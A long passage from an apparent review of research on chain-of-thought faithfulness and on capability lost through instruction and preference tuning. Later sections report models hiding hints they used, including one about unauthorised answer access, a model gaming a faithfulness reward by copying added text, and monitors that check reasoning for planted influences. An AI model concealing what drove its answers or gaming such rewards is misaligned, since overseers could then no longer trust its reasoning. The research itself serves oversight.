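- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

None of these guarantees the others. For example, decorative reasoning can be sufficient without being necessary, as when a model writes out 5! after it has settled on 120.

Necessity is the requirement most likely to reduce accuracy, because a model that can also answer without its written steps can sometimes be right when those steps are wrong. For example, suppose a model's written steps lead to the right answer on 90 of 100 easy problems, and the model can answer six of the other ten correctly without them. If it ignores the faulty steps in those six cases, it scores 96%. If its answers had to follow from the written steps, it would score 90%.

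Answering directly helps much less on hard problems. Suppose that written steps lead to the correct answer on 60 of 100 hard problems, and answering directly does so on only two. Relying on the steps then produces nearly all the correct answers, and forbidding direct answers lowers accuracy by at most two percentage points. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work that uses task difficulty, along with cuts and changes to the reasoning, to identify cases where a model relies on what it writes. Even in those cases, the model may not rely only on the text, and the text may omit part of the computation. The argument from hard problems therefore supports the claim that the model needs the written steps, but not that the steps are a complete record of its reasoning. The set of hard problems also changes as models improve, which would fit Lanham and colleagues'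 finding that larger models gave less faithful reasoning on most tasks.

The argument is weaker still if faithfulness means disclosing a shortcut rather than avoiding it. In one experiment, Jia and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic problems that came with a Stanford professor's guess at the answer. The guess was right 75% of the time, so a model could score about 75% by copying it. If the model said it was copying the guess, its explanation would be accurate and its score would not change. It would risk losing those correct answers only if it had to do the arithmetic itself.

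Their results on ordinary mathematics fit the reply from hard problems. They changed RL so that only the reasoning tokens contributed directly to the weight updates. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on problems without hints, it was as accurate throughout training as with standard RL, and by their measures its answers depended more on its reasoning.

### An early example: splitting a question into parts

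Prompting alone can block some shortcuts. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of prompting an Anthropic model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, to reason. For example, when asked whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, the model could reason freely in an ordinary chain of thought. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it wrote and answered smaller questions about when each band formed, all in one text. In factored decomposition, it answered each smaller question in a separate session without seeing the original question, then combined the answers.

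The researchers used 300 questions from each of four sets covering general knowledge, elementary science and common misconceptions. They cut the reasoning short and inserted mistakes into it. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer. Higher figures in the table's third and fourth columns, and lower figures in the last, indicate greater faithfulness.

| Method | Accuracy | Area over the early-answering curve | Answers changed by inserted mistakes | Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion |
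|---|---|---|---|---|
| No written reasoning | 79.7% | – | – | 16.6 points |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 10.8 | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6% | 11.7 | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 20.5 | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Factored decomposition did best on all three faithfulness tests. It was 4.2 points less accurate than an ordinary chain of thought, but still more accurate than answering without reasoning. Faithfulness may not account for the whole loss, because the model sometimes wrote a subquestion that made no sense without the original question, and so could not answer it. Better subquestions might recover some of the accuracy, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues suggest that training a model to decompose questions could improve the trade-off. Their plot of the three methods, which they label a Pareto frontier, shows only what three prompts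 achieved with one model.

Chain-of-thought decomposition was only 0.4 points less accurate than an ordinary chain of thought, and inserted mistakes changed its answers three times as often. But a wrong suggestion misled it more than it misled either of the other methods, so whether it is more faithful than an ordinary chain of thought depends on the test. The researchers averaged the tests with equal weight and concluded that it is.

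The ranking by accuracy also depends on whether the shortcut is good. When the user's suggestion was wrong, the more faithful method, factored decomposition, was also more accurate. Subtracting the losses in the last column leaves an accuracy of about 73% for factored decomposition and 65% for the ordinary chain of thought.

### Competing rewards

Training can fail to make a model both more accurate and more faithful, even when such a model exists. Suppose the reward is one point for a correct answer plus one point for reasoning that passes a faithfulness test. A common form of RL compares each response's reward with the average for the same question. If there are two responses, one correct but failing the faithfulness test and the other wrong but passing it, both earn the average of one point. Training then makes neither more likely, although either reward alone would have favoured one of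 them.

The gradients can conflict as well. Take a model with two weights, and let the gradient of the correctness reward be (2, 1) and that of the faithfulness reward (−4, 3). Training now moves up the gradients, because the aim is to raise a reward rather than lower a loss. Their sum is (−2, 4), so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the weights by (−0.2, 0.4). The effect on each reward is approximately

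correctness: 2 × (−0.2) + 1 × 0.4 = 0

faithfulness: (−4) × (−0.2) + 3 × 0.4 = 2.0

Correctness stalls while faithfulness rises, as Sivakumaran and colleagues observed when they combined two such rewards. But changing only the second weight by the same 0.4 would have raised correctness by 0.4 and faithfulness by 1.2. Yang and colleagues used the same remedy to counter forgetting.

A stall therefore doesn't show that a model has reached the frontier. In a smooth setting, some small step improves both rewards unless their gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one gradient is zero. The gradients in the example are about 117 degrees apart, so such a step exists.

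### What experiments could check

A single training run cannot test the constrained-optimum argument. If accuracy and faithfulness both rise, the starting model was inside the frontier, which is consistent with the argument. A better test would train many models as well as possible, with different weights on faithfulness, and plot the highest accuracy reached at each level of faithfulness. A downward slope would be evidence of a trade-off, and a flat line would suggest that there is none in that range. If faithfulness helps only by reducing overfitting, its benefit should shrink as the training data grow.

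According to the shortcut argument, any loss of accuracy should fall mainly on questions the model can answer without writing out its reasoning first. Researchers could identify these questions before training and compare them with the rest. They could also vary how often a planted hint is correct. Training a model to rely on its own reasoning should lower accuracy when the hint is right more often than that reasoning, and raise it when the hint is right less often. Training the model only to mention the hint should not change accuracy.

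If competing rewards are the cause, the loss should depend on how developers combine training for accuracy with training for faithfulness. Training for each separately, or removing the conflicting part of each update, should reach combinations of accuracy and faithfulness that training on a summed reward does not. If every method stops at about the same combination, an unavoidable tradeoff becomes the more likely explanation.

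## Before-and-after measurements: what instruction tuning costs in capability

When an instruction-tuned assistant does worse at some task than its pretrained base model, researchers call the loss an alignment tax. They use the same term for losses from preference training, RL on human preferences, and training a model to refuse harmful requests.

A lower test score doesn't always mean that the model knows less. It can have at least three causes, and each leaves a different pattern:

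- If the model has lost knowledge or skill, its score stays low however researchers prompt it or grade its answers.
- If its answers no longer have the form that the grader expects, a more lenient grader restores the score.
- If it needs a different prompt, adding a few worked examples restores the score.

The second and third causes overlap, because worked examples also show the model what form an answer should take. Researchers call a prompt with such examples few-shot and one without them zero-shot.

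### InstructGPT and its partial repair

The best-known early measurements come from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow its customers' instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, first fine-tuned GPT-3 on human demonstrations. They then applied RL, with rewards from a model of human preferences, and scores on several public benchmarks fell. To repair the damage, they mixed updates on pretraining text into the RL, which is a form of replay. These are the results for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters:

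| Test | Prompt | GPT-3 | Supervised | RL | RL with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading) | zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2 (reading) | few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | zero-shot | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
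| French to English | few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The supervised model's results on DROP suggest that tuning changed what the model needs in its prompt. Its zero-shot score fell by almost 12 points, but with four example passages in the prompt it did slightly better than GPT-3. The grading may explain the difference, because correct answers lose points for extra words. One DROP question asks which age group in a city had the second most people, and the expected answer is "25 to 44". The score, called F1, combines the share of the model's words that are in the expected answer with the share of the expected words that the model gives. If a model replies, "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44", and every word counts, only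 3 of its 12 words match, so the correct reply scores 0.4. Examples in the prompt teach the model to give the short form.

Even with few-shot examples, the model trained with RL alone scored 7.5 points below GPT-3 on DROP and 17.8 below on SQuADv2. Adding pretraining text to the training removed the few-shot loss on SQuADv2 and most of the loss on DROP, but translation scores remained about three points below GPT-3's. Some abilities improved in both versions. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the share of truthful and informative answers rose from 25% to 75% with RL alone and to 69% with pretraining text added.

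Ouyang and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty, which keeps the model's responses close to the original model's. On a smaller model, they raised the penalty to 100 times its usual strength. The reward fell sharply, and the benchmark scores still did not recover. Marek and colleagues had more success with a KL penalty, which they applied to text that resembled the pretraining data. Ouyang and colleagues applied theirs to responses to customers' prompts, so it perhaps did little to protect reading comprehension or translation. The repair with pretraining text also depended on when training stopped. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the smaller model for twice as long, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

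### Larger models that gained

Anthropic reported nearly the opposite result a month later. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models of several sizes on human preferences and tested them on seven benchmarks. The small models lost accuracy on a wide range of tests. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters beat their base models zero-shot and matched them few-shot, except on TriviaQA. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, had already found that milder measures, such as prompting, did not reduce the performance of large models.

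If a model improves only when the prompt contains no examples, it has probably learned to do without them more than it has gained knowledge. Still, Bai and colleagues' large models showed no general loss, while InstructGPT did. Part of this difference comes from the choice of tests, since InstructGPT lost most on reading comprehension and translation, which Bai and colleagues' seven benchmarks leave out.

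Both teams used HellaSwag, however. InstructGPT's zero-shot HellaSwag score fell by 3.8 points before the repair, and 2.8 of those points had been lost by the end of the supervised stage. Anthropic trained its assistants with RL alone, without a supervised stage of this kind. This would fit Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that RL causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but the two companies' models and data also differed.

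Bai and colleagues warned that studying only small models could give a wrong idea of large ones. Later results suggest that no fixed size separates small models from large ones. By 2024, instruction tuning was improving the benchmark scores of a 7-billion-parameter model.

### A loss measured from a peak

In *Disperse-Then-Merge*, Fu, Cai and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on growing amounts of instruction data, drawn from a set of 326,154 examples from 11 sources. As they added data, scores on MMLU and on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, rose quickly and then declined.

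They tested two common explanations for the decline: that the training examples were poor, and that the model was forgetting what it had learned in pretraining. To test the first, they kept only examples that an automatic evaluator had scored above 2.5. To test the second, they mixed in an equal amount of text from RedPajama, an open reconstruction of pretraining data. The decline remained in both cases, and they concluded that neither explanation was probably the main one.

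Fu and colleagues' result is stronger evidence against replaying reconstructed data than against forgetting as an explanation. They replayed RedPajama, which is a reconstruction of the original pretraining data, and Marek and colleagues found that replaying another developer's pretraining data can cause more forgetting than no replay. OpenAI could replay GPT-3's own pretraining data, which may be one reason its repair worked better.

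They explain this by suggesting that the model first learns to follow instructions in general and later learns mostly the quirks of the dataset, which damage its knowledge. To check this, they split the data into ten parts, held one back and trained on the other nine in turn. After each part, they divided the fall in loss on the training data by the fall on the held-out data. The ratio began at about 1 and rose to nearly 20, so very little of what the model learned late in training carried over to new examples. At that stage, loss fell most on rare words and symbols.

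This is evidence of overfitting, but the ratio doesn't measure how much the model overfits. Falls of 0.2 and 0.01 give the same ratio, 20, as falls of 0.02 and 0.001. The ratio also doesn't show that learning the quirks causes the drop in MMLU.

The remedy is a more direct test. Fu and colleagues split the data at random into four parts, trained a separate model on each and averaged their weights. Each model should pick up different quirks, so averaging should weaken those quirks while preserving the general ability the models share.

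| Test | Base model | Ordinary instruction tuning | With replay | Four models merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.96 | 49.74 | 49.46 | 50.43 |
| BBH | 39.41 | 42.78 | 43.05 | 44.46 |
| GSM8K | 13.57 | 18.50 | 18.27 | 20.62 |
| HumanEval | 12.20 | 17.68 | 15.24 | 18.29 |

Merging beat ordinary tuning on all nine benchmarks in the paper. On eight of the nine, it also beat all six of the other methods compared. Some of the margins are tiny. On HumanEval, the merged model's lead over ordinary tuning amounts to one of 164 programming problems. The results fit the explanation, though averaging several models can also help for other reasons, such as reducing random variation between training runs.

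Ordinary tuning on the full dataset also beat the base model on all nine benchmarks. The alignment tax in this paper is a drop from the best score the model reached with less data. Instruction tuning raised the base model's score by 3.8 points on MMLU and 3.4 on BBH.

### Refusals in the training data

The content of the instruction data might matter as much as the amount. In *The Poison of Alignment*, Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues (2023) blamed lost capability on answers in which an assistant declines to help. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on conversations from their own chat app combined with the public Guanaco dataset, once with these refusals and once without them.

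| Test | Base model | Tuned with refusals | Tuned without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.94 | 45.63 | 49.31 |
| BBH | 32.04 | 34.28 | 35.69 |
| HumanEval | 14.02 | 9.15 | 12.20 |
| DROP | 31.57 | 22.61 | 28.10 |

The paper reports that refusals made the model 4–33% worse. Each percentage is the difference between the two scores divided by the lower one, which is the convention for a gain. Calculated as losses from the higher score, they range from 4% to 25%. The largest is from HumanEval, where the two models solved about 15 and 20 of the 164 problems.

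Bekbayev and colleagues trained both models with the same settings, but removing the refusals cut the data by about a third. They report no model trained with a random third removed, so although refusals may well have done harm, their effect can't be separated from the effect of less training. The amount of training could matter a good deal here, since they noticed that more than one pass through the data made their models worse, and Fu and colleagues later saw scores on the same base model decline as instruction data grew.

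Refusals can't account for everything the tuned models lost, because the tuned model still scored below the base model on HumanEval and DROP without them. As with InstructGPT, part of the decline on DROP may come from fuller, chattier answers.

### Uneven losses from preference training

A study from November 2026 shows how much the tax can vary between tasks within one model. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B to work with company filings to the American financial regulator. The model first went through supervised fine-tuning on 862 examples. Yuan then applied a form of DPO eight times with different random seeds, and measured three tasks before and after this second stage. Each task had 160 questions:

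- Extraction: read a passage and return the company's stock symbol, the section of the filing and the date.
- JSON output: write a correctly structured request to a software tool.
- Routing: reply with one of five labels that say what kind of query the user has sent.

| Task | Before | After, average | Change in points | Range over eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 | −3.75 to +2.50 |
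| JSON output | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 | −6.25 to −1.88 |
| Routing | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 | −45.00 to −16.87 |

Many studies report "no significant difference" in a score, which can simply mean that they had too little data to detect one. Yuan instead used an equivalence test, which a task passes only if the 90% confidence interval for its change in score lies entirely within five points of zero. Extraction passed. JSON output had a small average loss but failed because one of its two intervals reached down to −5.31.

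The preference pairs help explain the pattern. In 447 of the 647 pairs, the preferred response was a detailed analysis of around 200 words, and the rejected one was a shortened version without figures and dates. The other 200 pairs concerned tool requests, and none concerned routing. Yuan suggests that training towards long prose did the most damage to the task with the shortest answers, but cautions that three tasks are too few to establish this. Alternatively, the model may have forgotten routing because it had learned it only recently. The preceding stage, supervised fine-tuning, had taught it both tool requests and routing labels, but the preference data gave it further practice only on tool requests. Extraction, which was not a task in either stage's data, survived.

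DPO can widen the gap between preferred and rejected responses without making the preferred ones more likely. Yuan added a term that held the probability of preferred responses steady, so over 96% of the growth in the gap came from making rejected responses less likely. By the end of training, the model gave each token of a rejected response roughly a million times less probability than at the start, at least in the compressed 4-bit form that Yuan trained. Yuan did not run a version without the added term, so it is unknown whether this suppression caused the damage to routing.

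The routing errors were only partly errors of format. Midway through training, 19.6% of replies were invented labels such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". By the end this had fallen to 10.6%, but the share of replies with a valid but wrong label had reached 25.8%. A more lenient grader would still have marked those wrong. They might reflect lost skill or, as in Li and Wagle's narrowly trained model, a bias towards certain labels.

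Midway through training, extraction accuracy appeared to have fallen to 61.6% because the grader required an exact match and the model had begun to write "1" where the answer key had "Item 1", or the reverse. When the grader treated the two as equal, accuracy was 98.8%.

The 30-point drop shows that a light intervention can badly damage one task, since Yuan trained only 0.034% of the model's parameters. It isn't an estimate of the usual loss from preference training, because the study used one small model, artificial preference pairs that were easy to tell apart, and three tasks from one field, with no general benchmark such as MMLU. The model had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, so the study did not measure that stage's effect on capability.

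### Knowledge kept, instruction following lost

Models often keep their general knowledge even after strange training. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3.6-27B false facts, such as that Britain had voted to remain in the European Union. They mainly wanted to know whether this makes a model behave badly in general, and found that it can. For two of the facts, they also checked the trained model's capabilities, to rule out that they had merely broken it.

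MMLU scores stayed within about one point of the original model's, but instruction following got worse. On IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, models trained on a false fact scored about five to eight points below models trained on the true version, which themselves scored below the original model. The researchers used the same questions and the same range of writing styles for both versions, so style alone probably doesn't explain the gap. However, they ran each version with only one random seed.

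The two tests also differ in what the model has to produce. The researchers scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters, so it did not have to write anything, whereas IFEval requires a whole response. Joshi and colleagues found the same split between the two kinds of test after fine-tuning a smaller model, and Li and Wagle's 4B model kept its scores on questions with fixed options even when it no longer stopped writing after its answer. A stable MMLU score is therefore good evidence that the model has kept its knowledge, but only weak evidence that it works as well as before as an assistant.

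This was narrow fine-tuning of a finished assistant, not the instruction tuning that first produces one. It shows that later training can take away an assistant's abilities, including the one that instruction tuning was supposed to add.

### Following a model through its stages

Comparing a base model with a finished assistant measures the combined effect of several kinds of training. *Tülu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, published an open recipe whose three stages are supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and RL with rewards for answers that a program can verify. The developers held out some tests while working on the recipe. Held-out tests give a fairer measure of capability loss, because developers who choose a recipe by its score on a benchmark will tend to avoid losses on that benchmark in particular.

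Scores from single stages can reveal losses that an average hides. *7B Fully Open Source Moxin-LLM/VLM* (2024) applied the Tülu 3 recipe to another small open model, with these results for the second stage:

| Test | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 60.11 | 64.76 |
| HellaSwag | 83.43 | 87.19 |
| MMLU | 60.56 | 58.36 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 77.56 | 76.32 |
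| Average | 70.42 | 71.66 |

Preference training raised the average score by 1.2 points, while MMLU fell by 2.2. A loss this small in a single model is weak evidence, but it suggests that scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests can fall after tuning.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a later model family from the Allen Institute that allows finer comparisons. Three lines of training start from the same base model. One is for extended reasoning, one is for conversation, and one applies RL directly to the base model, so researchers can study RL without a supervised stage before it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses 13 of these checkpoints to study how varied the models' answers are. It also runs the reasoning models with a prefilled, empty reasoning section, which helps separate the effect of training on the weights from the effect of writing out a chain of thought.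 The same method would also work for measuring accuracy.

Any comparison that includes the base model has to settle how to prompt it. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) notes that base models tend to be unstable when they answer questions directly, so it gives them three examples first. Because models also copy the formatting of examples, it tests one set with lists and emphasis and another with the same content in plain text.

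Whether instruction tuning lowers a benchmark score can depend on the prompt. On DROP, supervised fine-tuning lowered GPT-3's score by 11.7 points when both models answered without examples, but raised it by 0.6 points when both were given examples. If only the base model gets examples, which might seem fair because it was never trained to follow instructions, the decrease is 19.5 points. The first comparison is relevant to users who ask questions without examples, and the second to developers who can include examples in every prompt.

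A model may perform worse after post-training, meaning all training after pretraining, even though it still represents the relevant information internally. *Represented but misread* (2026) studies cases where post-training has changed how the model turns that information into an answer. It compares base and finished versions of models from the Qwen3, OLMo and Apertus families, and follows several of them stage by stage. If measurements of a model's activations still reveal the right answer after its written answers have become worse, the training has not erased the knowledge. Better prompts might bring it out, or further training might be necessary.

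### Which model to fine-tune further

Specialising a model that already follows instructions risks undoing some of its earlier training. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MuSC*, trained two such models further on 2,000 complex instructions, each with several requirements. The table includes three of the methods they tested. The first is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and the second, I-SHEEP, is supervised fine-tuning on examples that the model writes and filters itself. The third is the researchers' own variant of DPO, which also uses the model's own responses and takes the rejected ones from instructions with some of the requirements left out.

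| Model and further training | FollowBench | ComplexBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no further training | 62.4 | 61.5 | 21.1 |
| – ordinary supervised | 50.1 | 53.9 | 10.0 |
| – supervised, own examples | 63.5 | 62.9 | 20.2 |
| – preference training, own responses | 66.9 | 64.7 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct, no further training | 59.8 | 67.2 | 15.5 |
| – ordinary supervised | 47.4 | 65.9 | 9.5 |
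| – supervised, own examples | 55.5 | 67.1 | 16.5 |
| – preference training, own responses | 62.7 | 70.0 | 20.3 |

All three benchmarks measure how well a model follows instructions, so ordinary fine-tuning on instructions made both models worse at the skill it was meant to teach. Their responses also became more than a third shorter on average, which may have left less room to meet every requirement. Most of the loss disappeared when the model wrote its own supervised examples. This agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, in which forgetting depended on whether the training text came from the model itself.

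These results don't mean that a base model is the better starting point. It has less instruction-following ability to lose, but it would have to learn that ability from the new data, and 2,000 examples may be too few. It can also lose other abilities, as Huan and colleagues found when they trained a base model only on worked mathematics solutions.

For a small or narrow dataset, it is probably better to start from an instruction-tuned model, if the developer uses the model's own outputs or otherwise protects its earlier behaviour. With a large and varied set of instructions, a base model has a better chance of matching the instruction-tuned one. A direct test would train the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model on the same data, tune the settings for each, and compare their final scores. Comparing only the drop in each score would be misleading, because an instruction-tuned model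 that loses ten points can still score higher than a base model that loses none.

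## Experiments that train for accuracy: what happens to the reasoning

Tests of an alignment tax mostly score final answers. A model's reasoning can get worse while its answers stay right, so researchers have to measure the two separately. Lobo and colleagues measured both after fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 separately on medical questions (MedQA), common-sense reading questions (CosmosQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K). They tested all nine resulting models on these three datasets and on MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams.

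### Accuracy with and without reasoning

Each cell below gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, first for direct answers and then for answers that followed written reasoning.

| Model | Trained on | GSM8K | CosmosQA | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | MedQA | −31.6 / −10.4 | −4.6 / −15.6 | +5.4 / −6.8 | +13.1 / −4.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | CosmosQA | −20.3 / −29.4 | +6.4 / −16.0 | −2.9 / −48.2 | +2.8 / −23.0 |
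| Llama-3-8B | GSM8K | +14.3 / −12.4 | −1.1 / −3.0 | +1.3 / −12.4 | +5.4 / −4.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | MedQA | +0.5 / −14.4 | +2.9 / 0.0 | +1.3 / −4.8 | −1.0 / −5.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | CosmosQA | +0.8 / −4.6 | +1.3 / +0.6 | +0.7 / −3.0 | +1.3 / −0.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | −0.2 / −1.8 | +0.6 / −1.6 | +0.8 / −4.2 | +0.2 / −1.6 |
| GPT-4 | MedQA | +0.3 / −1.2 | +0.2 / −0.4 | +1.5 / +0.8 | +0.7 / +0.2 |
| GPT-4 | CosmosQA | 0.0 / −1.2 | +1.0 / +0.2 | +1.2 / +1.8 | −0.2 / +0.6 |
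| GPT-4 | GSM8K | +0.3 / −2.8 | +0.5 / +0.2 | +0.7 / −0.2 | +1.0 / −0.6 |

When the models wrote out their reasoning, all nine did worse on GSM8K than before fine-tuning, including the three that had trained on GSM8K itself. Across twelve results with reasoning for each model, Llama lost an average of 15.5 points, GPT-3.5 lost 3.5 and GPT-4 lost 0.2. Lobo and colleagues suggest that larger models generalise better and therefore need smaller changes to their weights. But they trained Llama with QLoRA and the GPT models through OpenAI's service, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

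The Llama result held at every LoRA rank tested. Lobo and colleagues repeated the training at ranks 8, 16 and 32, and accuracy with reasoning fell in all 36 combinations of rank, training set and test set. However, the size of the fall varied erratically with rank. Training on GSM8K lowered the CosmosQA score by 20.8 points at rank 8, 3.0 at rank 16 and 36.2 at rank 32, so any single figure in the table is weak evidence.

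Fine-tuning removed most of the accuracy Llama gained from reasoning. Before training on MedQA, it answered 53.0% of the MedQA questions correctly without reasoning and 64.2% with it. Afterwards it scored 58.4% without reasoning and 57.4% with it. Its direct answers had improved, but the original model with reasoning was still more accurate than the fine-tuned model with or without it. On GSM8K, too, the original model scored 80.2% with reasoning, while the model trained on GSM8K scored 67.8% at best. Only training on CosmosQA raised the model's best score on the dataset it was trained on, from 83.6% to 90.0%, both without reasoning.

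In the worst case, the reasoning seems to have stopped working altogether. After training on CosmosQA, Llama scored 16.0% on MedQA with reasoning, less than it would get by guessing among five options. It still scored 50.1% when it answered directly, so it had kept most of its medical knowledge. Some of its written reasoning was one sentence repeated ten times, as in the case of the painful eye. Lobo and colleagues give a similar example from mathematics. A trader buys wheat at $20 a bag, pays $2 a bag for transport, sells at $30 a bag and makes a $400 profit, and the question is how many bags he sold. The original model found a profit of $8 per bag and answered 50. A fine-tuned version left out the transport, got 40, changed this to 29 through a nonsensical calculation, and then kept repeating "He must have sold 29 bags".

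### Results of the three faithfulness tests

Lobo and colleagues ran the early-answering, filler and paraphrase tests, altering the reasoning after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps. After training on MedQA or CosmosQA, Llama generally kept its original answer more often in the early-answering and filler tests, and on average less often in the paraphrase test. All three changes suggest less faithful reasoning. Training on GSM8K reduced faithfulness less.

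The GPT models' faithfulness changed little after fine-tuning, but GPT-4's may already have been low. Its answers mostly stayed the same even when the researchers removed three quarters of the reasoning, both before and after fine-tuning. These tests can't detect much of a decline in a model whose answers hardly depended on its reasoning before fine-tuning.

In the Llama results, accuracy with reasoning fell along with the influence of that reasoning, so the model did not trade faithfulness for accuracy in the usual sense. Repetitive text would explain both declines, since ten copies of one sentence don't help a model find the answer, and deleting seven of them doesn't change its answer. The only gains were in direct answers, where faithfulness doesn't apply because there is no written reasoning.

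### Answers without reasoning

The training examples may have taught Llama not to reason. Lobo and colleagues wanted to study training on answers alone, and the MedQA and CosmosQA examples contained no reasoning. This kind of training did not improve accuracy on GSM8K, so there they used the worked steps that come with the dataset. The GSM8K model, whose reasoning stayed the most faithful, was therefore the only one trained on examples that contained reasoning.

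Lobo and colleagues offer a different explanation, that MedQA and CosmosQA need less complex reasoning than GSM8K and so lead to overfitting. But they also chose a learning rate for Llama 20 times higher on MedQA than on GSM8K, and used 23,000 examples from CosmosQA compared with 6,470 from GSM8K. The GSM8K model may have kept more of its reasoning simply because training changed it less.

*Preserving the trace* (Li and Debnath, 2026), a guide from the cloud-computing company Crusoe, provides separate support for the idea that bare answers do harm. Business data usually records outcomes but not the reasoning behind them. Li and Debnath report that when they fine-tuned reasoning models from three families on data of this kind, the written reasoning disappeared entirely. This result is more extreme than that of Lobo and colleagues, whose models still wrote numbered steps when the prompt required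 them.

Training on examples that include reasoning doesn't guarantee that the reasoning will keep influencing the model's answers. The medical model in *Knowledge or Reasoning?* was trained on worked examples, yet the average contribution of each reasoning step still fell, although padding may account for much of the drop. To isolate the effect of training on answers alone, researchers could train two copies of the same model on the same questions at the same learning rate, one with the reasoning steps and one without.

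### Rising accuracy and inconsistent reasoning

Reinforcement learning for correct answers avoids this problem, because the model trains on reasoning it writes itself. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied it to Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that takes images as well as text. The model trained on questions about counting objects and judging their positions, and some runs added about 2,100 geometry problems. A response earned 0.1 for having the right format, and 1 if its answer was also correct.

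The researchers count a response as faithful if its final answer agrees with the conclusion of its reasoning. For example, a model fails if it reasons that the left side of a bus faces the camera and then chooses "right". It passes if it decides on "left" at once and writes a justification afterwards, so the measure doesn't detect reasoning that played no part in choosing the answer. But a failure is clear evidence that something other than the stated reasoning determined the answer. Another language model judged the agreement, and when they compared three such judges, all three gave the same verdict on 89% to 94% of responses.

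As training went on, accuracy rose but answers increasingly disagreed with the reasoning before them. Task performance and faithfulness really did diverge here, unlike in the Llama results. Adding the geometry problems improved accuracy on other visual tasks but did not stop the disagreement from growing. Zhao and colleagues caution that the random seed sometimes mattered more than the choice of training data.

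A likely reason for the drift is that these questions don't require written reasoning. The researchers tested five models that other teams had trained with RL from the same starting model, and gave each one an empty reasoning section so that it had to answer immediately. Across five benchmarks, accuracy changed by between −2.3 and +6.2 points. If the model can read the answer directly from the image, rewarding correct answers doesn't train it to keep its written reasoning consistent with its choice, as we would expect from the shortcut argument for easy problems.

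Zhao and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they added a caption or an opening line of reasoning to 40% of the counting and position questions, and made half of these additions misleading. The trained model became much better at ignoring misleading captions and somewhat better at recovering from misleading openings, but its reasoning still became less consistent with its answers. Second, they rewarded the model only when its answer was correct and agreed with its reasoning, which kept the two consistent.

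Combining the two remedies taught the model to repeat the added caption or opening, not to tell true additions from false ones. The faithfulness reward checked only that two pieces of text agreed, and copying was the easiest way to make them agree. When the addition was correct, repeating it also made the answer right, so the model earned the full reward.

### Early gains that level off

Some RL experiments have found the opposite trend, at least for a while. In 2025, Anthropic measured how often two reasoning models of the time mentioned the hints they had used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. For a more troubling group of hints, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, Claude's rate was 41% and R1's was 19%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not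 explain the omissions.

Anthropic's researchers expected that training on harder problems would make a model depend more on its reasoning, and so disclose more. They rewarded an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet for correct answers to difficult mathematics and coding problems. Hint attribution at first rose by 63% of its starting value on MMLU and by 41% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It then levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively, despite much more training.

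Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, examined when such gains occur. Monitorability is how well an outside reader can tell from a model's reasoning what influenced its answer. They used another language model as the reader, or monitor, to look for signs of a planted hint. Their score multiplies the share of real influences that the monitor caught by the share of cases without any influence that it correctly passed. A monitor that catches 60% and passes 90% scores 0.54, while one that flags every case scores zero because it passes none.

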